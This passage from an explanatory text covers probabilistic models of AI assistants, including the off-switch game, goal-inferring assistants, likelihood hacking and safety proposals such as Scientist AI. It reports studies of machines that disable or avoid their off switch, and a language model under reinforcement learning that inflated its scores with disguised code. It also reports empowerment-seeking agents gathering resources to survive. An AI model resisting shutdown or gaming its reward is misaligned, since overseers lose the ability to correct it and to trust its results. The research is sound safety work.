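| 0 (chooses at random) | 0.25 | never strictly better |

The machine acts without asking above the range and switches itself off below it. The first row illustrates a theorem in *The Off-Switch Game*. If the human is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. If the machine is certain which it is, deferring is optimal only when the human never errs.

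For a machine whose belief about the action's value is a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the advantage of deferring over the best alternative:

```
advantage  =  variance * slope  -  |mean| * P(human overrules)
```

The slope is the average increase in the human's probability of permitting the action for each extra unit of value. The last term is the machine's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. More variance therefore favours deferring, as long as the human's choices follow her interests.

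A confidently wrong prior removes the machine's incentive to defer. Suppose the action is good only 30% of the time but the machine estimates 99%. With alpha at 1, the machine values acting at 1.95 and deferring at 1.74, so it acts. Acting actually yields −1.5 on average, whereas deferring would have yielded 0.43.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but accomplish less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

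The machine may also have other ways to learn. Suppose it can first run a test that is right 90% of the time. If the test favours the action, the machine's confidence rises from 70% to 95%, above the 92% limit, so it acts without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model is limited because it treats the human as the only source of information about the goal. With another source, a machine might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

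### An assistant that watches and listens

The human in this game says only yes or no. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that infers a person's goal from actions and instructions together. CLIPS extends SIPS, the goal-inference method written in Gen. In the notation of the earlier programs, its model of a person looks roughly like this:

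```
var human = function(state, goal) {
  var plan = jointPlan(state, goal);
  var move = sample(nextMove(plan, state));
  var command = sample(someStepsOf(plan, state));
  var words = sample(languageModel(command));
  return { move: move, words: words };
};
```

CLIPS models a person who plans for both herself and the assistant, with softmax noise, and then takes her own next step. When she speaks, she picks a few important steps from the plan, and a language model turns them into English. CLIPS runs this model backwards to infer the goal from the person's moves and words. During this inference, the language model only estimates how likely someone is to phrase a given command in a given way, and is not used to infer the goal or make the plan.

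For example, someone puts three plates on a table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" They don't say how many, but given the plates, they are most likely setting the table for three, so CLIPS fetches three of each.

The assistant must not treat its own behaviour as evidence about the person's goal. If it has stood still so far, conditioning on this would suggest that the person wants something that needs no help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by treating the assistant's actions as interventions, the same correction that fixed the disk-backup program.

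CLIPS then picks the action with the lowest expected remaining cost, averaged over the possible goals. In one problem, the person asks it to unlock a red door, and there are two red doors. One leads to both gems she might want, so CLIPS unlocks that one without having to determine which gem she wants.

The tests used 30 puzzles with doors, keys and four gems, and 25 household problems. For the puzzles, 100 people in the United States also judged the goal and chose how the assistant should help, which gave 50 judgements per puzzle. In this table, precision is the share of the chosen help that was right, and recall is the share of the right help that was chosen:

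| Puzzle results | Probability given to true goal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Participants | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Inference from words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Inference from actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Following the literal instruction efficiently | – | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

CLIPS's judgements correlated with the participants' averages at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for help. The median participant's correlations with these averages were 0.85 and 0.87. In the household problems, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone.

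The comparison with GPT-4V, a model from 2023, is little guide to how current models would perform. The comparisons with versions of CLIPS that use only words or only actions are more useful, because these versions share the rest of its code and so isolate the benefit of combining the two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured how much the assistant's help shortened the task, but in those tests a simulated person followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes people do.

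CLIPS enumerates every goal, which becomes impossible when there are too many. Zhi Xuan's *Research Statement* describes a later version of SIPS that proposes goals based on what the person has achieved so far. This version matched the accuracy of exact inference over up to 800 goals and took as little as 0.08 seconds per action.

### Deciding whether to ask

CLIPS also never asks a question. Its rule for choosing actions assumes that the goal is about to become known, so it assigns no value to information. The off-switch game simplifies differently, by assuming that asking takes none of the human's time. If asking took up time worth 0.7 units, deferring at alpha = 1 would be worth 1.19 − 0.7 = 0.49, and the machine would act without asking.

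Two newer assistants weigh the burden of interrupting a person before they ask a question. They replace much of the probabilistic program with a language model's judgements, which lets them consider goals that nobody listed in advance. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents a cooking robot called BALI. It asks a question when its uncertainty about the meal exceeds a penalty for interrupting, which rises sharply after each question and then gradually falls. In 967 simulated meals, BALI made an average of 4.9 mistakes without questions. With about two questions per meal it made 4.1, or 3.1 with a larger language model, while the other methods made at least 11. The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, and the only real-robot trials were three with members of the research group.

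An assistant that is uncertain what someone wants doesn't always need to ask. The person who wanted a red door unlocked might have been after either of two gems, but the answer wouldn't have changed which door the assistant should open. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents REVOIR, an assistant that estimates how much an answer would improve its next action. In the paper's question-answering tests, REVOIR keeps five guesses about what the user wants, weighted by a language model's scores. For each question it might ask, it simulates an answer under each guess, updates the weights and estimates how good its response would then be. It asks a question when the average of these estimates, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the value of acting now. The earlier agent used the same calculation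 to decide whether to ask a bystander about champagne.

In a simulated kitchen where users had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of these preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In the question-answering tests, the language model GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when it reasoned on its own at higher effort, which suggests that extra reasoning doesn't by itself make an assistant check what the user meant.

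When users can correct REVOIR afterwards, it asks fewer questions and relies on corrections instead. The other methods that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested needed more questions and corrections in total. Relying on corrections makes sense when a user can reject a wrong answer in a few words, but some actions can't be undone. The cost function in the question-answering tests counted only the words that users read and wrote. For an assistant that can delete files, the modeller would have to add a term for irreversible damage.

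### When the model of the human is wrong

All these assistants decide whether to ask by predicting how a person will respond. In these two cases from the off-switch program, underestimating the human loses more than overestimating her. If the machine assumes an alpha of 0.1 but the human never errs, it acts and gets 0.5 when deferring would have given 1.4, a loss of 0.9. If it assumes an alpha of 1 but the true value is 0.1, it defers and gets 0.39 when acting would have given 0.5, a loss of 0.11.

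A designer might therefore want to give the machine an overly favourable model of people. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, doubts that this would work, because an assistant needs an accurate model of human psychology for many tasks. His main example is an assistant, Rob, that could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer is always right. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob stops asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

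This result depends on the kind of errors Alice makes. If she chose by softmax with alpha at 1, she would give the wrong answer about 1.4% of the time, which is above Neth's limit. But asking would still be worth 40.48, because nearly all her errors would occur when she had little preference either way. The incentive to ask is much more robust if people's errors become rarer as the stakes rise. Neth's examples of misleading answers include lies, self-deception and misheard speech, which needn't follow that pattern.

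Neth also distinguishes deferring to Alice from learning from her. At an ε of 2%, if Alice says no, Rob still assigns a 15.5% chance to her liking the hotel. Booking it is then worth 0.155 × 45 − 0.845 × 5 ≈ 2.8, so Rob would book anyway if it were allowed to ignore her answer. Neth points out that an agent can even rationally refuse free information if it gives extra weight to the worst case or doubts that it will update its beliefs correctly. The second condition could easily apply to an assistant that relies on approximate inference.

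One reply is that a machine shouldn't always defer. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues, who found that a machine with a good model of an imperfect human can serve her better by acting on her underlying preferences than by obeying her. Neth accepts that disobedience can be rational for the machine, but objects that this makes safety depend on the machine's prior. The off-switch game was attractive because designers can't specify people's preferences correctly, but a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard to specify.

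Even a correct model of a perfectly rational human doesn't guarantee deference, because the machine may know things that she doesn't. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

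| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could leave every decision to her, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that limited communication between the two, or more information for the human, can make the assistant defer less.

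Programming errors are harder to handle. If the modeller leaves out the minus sign in `worth`, the possible values are 2 and 3, so the model has only good outcomes. No answer from the human can correct this, because her refusal can't be evidence of a bad outcome that the prior excludes. With alpha at 1, the machine assigns a value of 2.3 to acting and 2.09 to deferring, so it acts.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyses a similar sign error with higher stakes. In Carey's game, 10% of machines have the error, and for half of users it leads to a loss of 50. The average result is then negative whatever the human does, even if she can order the machine to shut down. If the machine is hard-coded to obey that order, she can average 0.9. But the faulty machine can still do harm if it avoids the situation in which she could give the order.

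Milli and colleagues proposed that a machine should obey for a trial period, check whether its model predicted the human's orders, and keep obeying if it did not. Carey describes a machine that passes this check because it treats two different actions as the same one. It predicts perfectly that the human will choose "the action", then always carries out the worse of the two. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that overrides the rest of the system. The machine must also have no incentive to remove the module, even if its prior and reward function are wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not build one.

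## Letting language models write the programs

CLIPS uses a language model only to estimate how someone might phrase a command. A language model can also write the probabilistic program itself, turning a description or a set of examples into code. An inference engine then works out what follows from that code. The language model supplies general knowledge about things like keys and doors, and the engine applies Bayes' rule consistently. A person can also read the code to check its assumptions before relying on the conclusions.

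### From a description to a goal

*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind. In one scenario, Alice is on a game show with three trophies. Gold is two steps east of her, silver three steps south and bronze five steps south. She walks four steps south, and the system has to infer which trophy she wants.

GPT-3.5 translates the description into code, one sentence at a time. In the notation of the earlier programs, the result looks roughly like this:

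```
condition(position(gold) === east(alice, 2));
condition(position(silver) === south(alice, 3));
condition(position(bronze) === south(alice, 5));
var moves = ['south', 'south', 'south', 'south'];
```

The rest of NIPE contains no language model. It samples a map that fits the conditions, and for each move Alice could have made, a planner computes how many steps she would then need to reach each trophy. A softmax rule turns these step counts into probabilities for her moves. The prior gives each trophy a probability proportional to 1 divided by the number of steps needed to reach it, so nearby trophies are more likely.

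If picking up a trophy takes one step and alpha is 1, getting gold takes 3 steps, silver 4 and bronze 6. Before Alice moves, the probability that she wants gold is 44%, silver 33% and bronze 22%. If the trophy she wants is straight ahead, she steps towards it with probability 71%, because any other direction adds two steps. If she wants bronze, the probability that she takes four steps south is therefore 0.71^4, or 26%. If she wants silver, it is only 3%, because the fourth step takes her past it. If she wants gold, it is about 0.002%. After she has taken four steps south, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 84% that she wants bronze and 16% that she wants silver.

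The people in Ying and colleagues' experiment also favoured bronze, whereas GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured silver when asked to answer directly. Over 18 scenarios, the correlation with people's average judgements was 0.93 for NIPE, 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's correlation was close to zero on scenarios with an unusual rule, that a key opens only doors of a different colour, but NIPE needed only a correct translation of the rule, which the planner then followed.

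These models are more than three years old and answered without first reasoning step by step, so the gap is weak evidence about current models. A more lasting weakness in NIPE's design is that it treated any translation that ran and passed some basic tests as certainly correct. If GPT-3.5 had swapped the positions of silver and bronze, the engine would have given silver 84%, with no sign of a mistake.

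### Learning a world from examples

A system can catch some of these mistakes by testing the code against data. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* does this with a method called POMDP Coder. The language model receives ten human demonstrations and a list of the possible states, actions and observations. It then writes four short functions in Pyro, a PPL based on Python. These functions describe how an episode starts, what each action does, what the agent observes and what reward it gets. The demonstrations don't have to show good play, because the method learns how the world works and a planner chooses the actions.

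The method scores each function by its *coverage*, the share of recorded events that the function gives a probability above zero. It runs the function many times and sends the language model any recorded event that never comes up, and the language model rewrites the code. The planner then acts in the world, and each episode adds data for the next round of repairs.

POMDP Coder matched or beat three alternatives in two classic toy problems and five MiniGrid worlds (small grids with obstacles such as lava and locked doors). The alternatives were asking the language model for each action, copying the demonstrators, and building tables of how often each event occurred. The language model on its own often got stuck in loops, walking into obstacles even though it had examples of collisions. Demonstrations and the agent's own experience were both useful to POMDP Coder. The agent walked into lava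 when it learned only from demonstrations, because no demonstrator had died there, and it rarely found out what a key was for when it learned only from its own experience.

The researchers also had a Boston Dynamics Spot robot search for an apple in a small room and a large lobby. The language model used the ten demonstrations to write a program that placed the apple only on one kind of furniture, such as the round tables. With this program, the robot searched more efficiently than one that treated every unseen place as equally likely. But if someone later left the apple on a chair, such a program would give the chair a probability of zero, and the robot could not correct this by making more observations.

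Coverage also ignores how probable an event is. In one of the toy problems, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and listening identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. A program that puts this figure at 50% has the same perfect coverage as one that gets it right. Yet hearing the tiger twice on the left raises the agent's confidence that it is there from 50% to 97% under the correct program, while under the wrong one it stays at 50%. The paper acknowledges that coverage encourages overly broad distributions, but its other measures led to more overfitting.

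Several other limits matter outside the laboratory. People had to design the list of states and observations, the states and actions had to be discrete, and after each episode the method needed the true state at every step. This was easy to provide for the apple, because finding it reveals where it was.

### How a program can cheat on its score

The usual way to score a statistical program is by its marginal likelihood, the probability it gives to the data after averaging over everything it doesn't know. This does distinguish 85% from 50%, but only if the program's probabilities are real probabilities. Consider this model of one coin toss:

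```
var model = function(toss) {
  observe(Bernoulli({ p: 0.5 }), toss);
  factor(Math.log(2));
};
```

The first line gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. The second doubles both, so they add up to 2. Adding two copies of the same probability density has the same effect. The table compares this program with others on a coin that really lands heads 70% of the time. The score is the average logarithm of the number that the program gives to the observed toss:

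| Program | Heads | Tails | Total | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct bias | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.61 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.69 |
| Fair coin, doubled | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Fair coin, multiplied by 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 8.52 |
| Fair coin, toss counted twice | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −1.39 |

The doubled program scores higher than the correct one without explaining anything about the coin. In a larger model, a constant like this would cancel out when the inference engine rescales the runs, leaving the conclusions unchanged, so someone who looked only at them would not notice the error.

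*Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) calls this *likelihood hacking*, and defines it as writing a program whose numbers for all possible datasets don't add up to 1 (or integrate to 1, for continuous data). The definition includes hacks that lower the score, such as counting a coin toss twice. With continuous data, counting twice can raise the score. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a height of about 4 at its centre, and counting a data point there twice squares that to about 16.

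To test whether training would produce such programs, Karwowski and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a small language model, Qwen3-4B. The model wrote programs describing three coin tosses in PyMC, another Python-based PPL, and its reward was the log marginal likelihood. An honest program can't score above 0 on this task, because no probability is greater than 1. Both training runs produced scores of up to 20, the cap the researchers had set. The researchers checked a few programs every five steps and found a hack by step 5 in each run.

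Most of the high-scoring hacks used `pm.Potential`, PyMC's version of `factor`, sometimes under a reassuring label such as "regularisation". The instructions listed `pm.Potential` as an allowed construct, so the language model did not have to discover it. Hacks remained rare in these short runs of fewer than 30 steps. Of about 34,600 valid programs, 106 scored above 0.

In a second experiment, on straight-line regression, one program added the squares of its own prediction errors to its score, so it scored higher the worse it fitted the data. It scored 1,842, while the average was about −3. During training, however, the language model's output narrowed to a small set of mostly correct programs.

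### Three rules and two checkers

Karwowski and colleagues proved that no program in a simple PPL can hack if it follows three rules:

1. It uses each data point exactly once, in an `observe` statement. After that, it may use the value freely.
2. It never adds an arbitrary number to its score, so `factor` is forbidden.
3. It compares data only with proper distributions, whose probabilities add up to 1. Weighted mixtures of distributions are allowed, but plain sums are not.

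The first rule also prevents a program from reading the result of a coin toss and then predicting it with certainty, which would give heads and tails a probability of 1 each.

The proof takes the data points one at a time. With two tosses, the program gives the first a probability q(y1) and the second a probability q(y2 | y1), which may depend on the first. The probabilities for the second toss add up to 1 whatever the first toss was, so summing over the first toss also gives 1. The same argument works for any number of data points. When the total is fixed at 1, the program whose predictions match the true frequencies gets the highest average score on new data, as in the first row of the table.

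The second rule would reject every softmax agent in the earlier sections, because they all use `factor`. Their use of `factor` isn't hacking, because the inner `Infer` rescales the action probabilities to add up to 1 before an observer compares them with data. For a short list of actions, a modeller could satisfy the rule by calculating the softmax probabilities and passing them to a categorical distribution.

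Two checkers apply these ideas to real languages. One, SafePyMC, inspects a PyMC model before inference and rejects it if it contains `pm.Potential` or an unrestricted custom density, or if its observations aren't tied to the supplied data. It rejected all 20 discovered exploits in a test set and accepted an honest model. The test was narrow, because the researchers had picked the exploits from the highest-scoring programs, and banning `pm.Potential` was enough to catch them all. One honest model is also too few to show how often the checker rejects honest models. In a larger test on 37,339 valid programs, SafePyMC rejected all 116 that had scored above 0. It can never catch every exploit, because Python code can alter almost anything while it runs.

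SafeStan checks the text of programs written in Stan, a PPL with a more restricted syntax, before they run. The researchers automatically translated the PyMC programs into Stan and checked them with a light version of SafeStan during 12 training steps. This version and a simple text filter penalised eight of 4,800 programs, five of them only because a comment mentioned `pm.Potential`. Across all the coin experiments with an exact audit, 11 of 961 sampled programs had the wrong total in runs without a checker, compared with none of 638 in runs that used either SafeStan or a separate language model acting as a judge.

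The rules also reject some legitimate models. Of 1,163 Stan models collected from the web, 62% could pass SafeStan unchanged or with mechanical edits. The researchers estimate that replacing improper priors with very wide proper ones and adding a built-in mixture operator would raise this share to 79.5%.

### Valid programs that are false

The fair-coin program in the table follows all three rules but is still wrong about the coin. Enough tosses would expose it, because it scores lower than the correct program. But some false models can't be detected from data. For example, Tom and his reversed version give the same probability to every dinner, so their programs will always get the same score. Similarly, memo's compile-time checks can reject impossible knowledge but not a false belief about where Ali goes.

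A program can also exploit the software that calculates its score. Marginal likelihoods usually have to be estimated by sampling, and a valid program might score well because the sampler handles it badly or a number overflows. Karwowski and colleagues don't address these numerical failures, but they expect harder models to create new ways to cheat because they need cruder approximations.

### Resting safety on a world model

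Some researchers want to build explicit probabilistic models into AI systems as well as use them to describe agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model generates theories about causes and weights them by how well they fit the data and how short they are, with each extra bit in a theory's description halving its prior probability. A neural network then answers questions by averaging over the theories.

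One proposed use is as a guardrail for other AI systems. Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm under one theory, which has a probability of 90%, and a 30% chance under a rival theory, which has a probability of 10%. The average risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30% ≈ 3.1%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action. A system that used only the more probable theory would allow it, because 0.1% is below the limit.

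The calculation works only if the rival theory is among those considered. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a search through possible theories can miss good ones, and suggest including every theory that human scientists have proposed. They note that the methods they would use to generate theories have so far worked only in narrow domains. A guardrail that measures harm by what people want would also have the reversed-goal problem, which favouring short theories doesn't solve.

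Guaranteed-safe designs combine a world model, a formal statement of what counts as unacceptable, and a verifier that proves an upper limit on the probability of an unacceptable outcome. Bengio and colleagues cite 2024 work by Dalrymple and others on obtaining such guarantees from models. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which funded the research on likelihood hacking, supports related work.

Such a proof would establish only that a plan meets the risk limit in the world model. Suppose the limit on Alice's risk of falling during her hike is 1%, and in the world model she slips on one step in a thousand. If half of all slips go downhill, her four steps along the edge carry a total risk of 0.2%, so the verifier approves the route. But if she really slips on one step in ten, the risk is 19%, even though the proof is correct for the model.

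### Can a predictor stay a predictor?

The red-light player shows that a predictor can easily be turned into an agent, because it chose its moves by inferring which action was probable given success. Someone could ask Scientist AI the same kind of question, carry out the answer, add the result to the next question and repeat. That loop would be an agent even though the predictor would have no goal of its own.

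Bengio and colleagues accept this objection. They propose that a second copy of the system check each question and answer, and withhold any answer that is too likely to lead to harm. They also say that technical measures are not enough and that we will need laws and treaties. This seems right, because anyone who controls the system could remove the second copy.

They have a stronger reply to the worry that the predictor might become an agent by accident. Its training would use a fixed dataset and never reward it for changing the world. It would also keep no memory between questions, so it could not pursue a plan from one to the next. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as depending on intelligence, the ability to act and the pursuit of goals. They aim to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

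A predictor can affect the world through its answers. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction true. If it predicts that the bank will survive, the bank may survive. Either answer could be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. That question has a single correct answer, as long as the imagined situation doesn't contradict the information the system already has. But the answer may no longer be accurate once people read it.

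In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a mathematical safety case for this kind of predictor, from a team led by Bengio. An argument that the predictor has no hidden goals addresses the accidental route to agency, but a user could still build the loop.

### When checking costs more than writing

The two main coin experiments produced about 45,000 programs. Reading each one for five minutes would take a person almost 3,800 hours. A quick reader could also miss some of the hacks, because their labels made them look like good statistical practice.

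Some automatic checks take much longer than others. The time needed to check a program's text grows only with the length of the text. Checking directly that the probabilities add up to 1 requires going through every possible dataset, and there are 8 of these for three coin tosses but over a billion for thirty. Even with three tosses, the result can be unclear. Karwowski and colleagues audited 108 programs that had scored above 0 and found numerical evidence of hacking in 86, but could not reach a conclusion about the other 22.

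The earlier tests for agent programs can also run automatically, but with many candidates, some faulty ones will pass by luck. If each of 1,000 faulty programs has a 1% chance of passing a test, about ten will pass, and a system that keeps only the successes will present those ten. The final test should therefore use cases that were not used to choose the program.

Since generating code takes little effort, a researcher can also check a description by asking for several programs based on it and comparing their predictions. If the programs disagree, as the three versions of softmax did about whether to take a prize or wait, the description leaves a choice open. Agreement is weaker evidence that the description is complete, because programs from the same language model may share a mistake.

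Facts about the world still have to come from outside the program. For example, the penalty for running red lights works only if the referee catches cheats often enough. A language model can write the game with any detection rate in seconds, but someone would have to observe nearly 400 cheats to measure the real rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

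## Judging what a small model says about a trained agent

Even if we measured how often the referee catches cheats, we still wouldn't know whether a trained agent responds to a referee as the program's player does. The agent and the player are built very differently, so a reader has to work out which parts of the program correspond to anything in the trained agent.

### Reading a program and reading a network

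An agent program keeps its goal, beliefs and decision rule in separate named parts, which a critic can change one at a time. A neural network is a very large set of numbers that training adjusts together, none of them labelled as a goal or a belief. Blackwell, Church and colleagues, in *Usability of Probabilistic Programming Languages*, call this the price of universality. A network can fit almost any data, so a good fit reveals little about the process behind the data. By contrast, a straight-line model has only a few parameters, each with a meaning.

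A network may not have a goal in the program's sense. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures how well a candidate utility function predicts an agent's actions by finding the noisy planner with that utility that best predicts them. If the best planner has an alpha close to 0, the candidate goal predicts little better than random choice. A good score would show that the goal is useful for predicting the network's actions, but not that the network stores the goal anywhere.

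Readable code can still have unforeseen consequences. Every line of Tom's faulty dinner program was easy to read, but it sent him to the wrong restaurant. Blackwell and colleagues add that guaranteeing correct inference is impractical in languages that can express any model. They also warn that more complex models may lose the appeal of simple ones.

Adding a neural network to a program makes the program less transparent. In CLIPS, for example, a language model estimates how likely someone is to phrase a command in a certain way. A reader can check how the program uses that estimate, but not how the language model arrived at it.

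### Counterexamples, proofs and numbers

A single counterexample refutes a claim about all agents, no matter how small the model is. SatisfIA's apple harvester could have picked two apples a day, but penalties meant to prevent extreme actions led it to pick six on some days and none on others. This refutes the claim that such penalties always prevent extremes, but it doesn't show how often a trained agent would have the same problem.

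A proof about a small model carries over to a trained agent wherever its assumptions hold. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a human and an assistant who interact over many rounds. The human sees the state of the world, but the assistant sees only the human's actions. The benchmark is the best pair of policies in hindsight. With the paper's algorithms, the pair's average result approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that benchmark. The bound on the total shortfall from that level grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. The bound per round therefore shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds.

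The assistant can use any learning method whose average regret goes to zero over time, so the proof would cover a neural network shown to have this property. But the proof also requires the human to follow the algorithm written for them, which real users may not do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that guaranteeing more than 63% is computationally intractable. That limit applies to trained assistants too, at least in the hardest games.

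A threshold or frequency from a gridworld doesn't carry over to other settings without further evidence. The off-switch machine's thresholds for deferring, for instance, came from invented payoffs. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a robot learned to increase a human's power to reach possible goals. It fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way in all five runs, but a method that failed 45% of the time would still succeed five times in a row with probability 0.55^5, or about 5%. This calculation applies only to new runs in the same gridworld, not to a different map or a larger robot.

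A prediction about the kind of behaviour to expect may still hold at a larger scale, but someone has to test it. In theory, agents that maximise *empowerment*, their capacity to control their surroundings, should gather resources and try to survive. Most earlier work used worlds small enough to list every state in a table. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, applied the idea in larger worlds by training agents to reach states from which they can carry out many skills. The predicted behaviours appeared, and in the game Crafter the agents built a house.

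### What stays out unless someone writes it in

A trained agent can learn the wrong goal, but an agent program can't, because its author typed the goal in. Deep RL agents that play the video game Pong reach a perfect score, and maps of the parts of the screen that influence them look sensible. Yet TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts* reports that their performance drops against a lazier opponent, which should be easier to beat. The usual opponent follows the ball, so an agent can do well by watching the opponent's paddle. Someone writing a Pong agent as a program would probably give it the ball's position and never encounter this problem.

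A modeller can add a wrongly learned goal by hand:

```
var utility = flip(0.1) ? avoidReferee : obeyLights;
```

The program can then work out what a player with the wrong goal would do. But the 0.1 is the modeller's guess, and only experiments with trained networks can show how often training produces such a goal. Several other things are missing from a small model unless its author includes them:

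- actions outside the agent's list, such as blinding the referee
- differences between the world in training and the world in use
- information that the agent has but doesn't act on
- people who change their behaviour once they know how the agent works

### Training an assistant to play the game

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assistance games work with neural networks. A player builds a house in a Minecraft-like world of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each wrong change. There are about 10^400 possible houses, so no program could enumerate them as CLIPS enumerates goals.

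PPO, a standard deep RL method, failed at this. Early in training most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this change could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by stopping the human from acting.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from choosing what to do. Its network outputs a suggested action, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the block type at each location in the finished house, and a prediction of the human's next action. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate what might happen after each possible action. When the assistant worked with a simulated player on new houses, the player's actions fell from 200 to 158, and the completed share of the house rose from 71% to 80%. The assistant did equally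 well when it acted on the network's suggestions without searching, so the benefit came from training, not extra computation during play.

The simulated player had to change too. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several models with records of five people building houses:

| Model of the player | Prediction error | House finished after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, close to softmax | 12.23 | 79% | 99% |
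| Search for the highest reward | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation of people | 1.89 | 9% | 41% |
| Imitation plus search | 1.98 | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% |

The error is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a person's actual move. Assuming natural logarithms, an error of 12.23 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in 200,000, and 1.98 corresponds to 14%. The near-softmax player was far too fast and almost useless for predicting what people did. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the combination of imitation and search for their main assistant. That combination resembles the agent that is penalised for leaving its default policy, with the default learned from human play.

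Human participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. If the assistant made the walls too tall and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others. The small models predict this behaviour because a correction is evidence about the goal.

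The trained agent keeps the structure of the small model's game, in which the human and the assistant share a reward, only the human knows the goal, and the assistant plans while it is uncertain. It doesn't use exact Bayesian inference or the softmax human. A reader can still inspect the house the network predicts, so some transparency remains, but nothing guarantees that the network updates its prediction by Bayes' rule. The theorem about when a machine defers therefore doesn't automatically apply to the network, and the experiments measured how much the assistant helped with building, not whether it would let a person switch it off.

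*MindZero* (2026) also updates a guess about someone's mental state as they act. It trains a multimodal language model to make this inference without human-labelled examples of mental states.

### Targets in deep reinforcement learning

SatisfIA's target-seeking design has had more trouble with neural networks. *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces this work to a bachelor's internship at the Potsdam Institute. The program trained networks to estimate the range of totals that an agent can still reach, instead of computing it.

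An agent with a target needs accurate value estimates, while a maximiser only needs to rank the actions correctly. The earlier agent, with a target of 5 and two actions worth 2 and 10, should take the better action 37.5% of the time. Suppose a half-trained network estimates the values at 1 and 5. A maximiser would still choose correctly, but the target agent would take the better action every time, because it estimates that action's value at exactly 5, and would get 10. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* reports this pattern in practice. Early in training, the value estimates were too low, so agents maximised even though they were designed not to.

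A simpler rule, which subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives, gave more stable results but lacks the guarantee. In one of the post's examples, an agent with a target of 10 has a 50% chance of receiving 15 on its first move, and it can't bring the total back down later. Otherwise it ends with exactly 10, so its average is 12.5.

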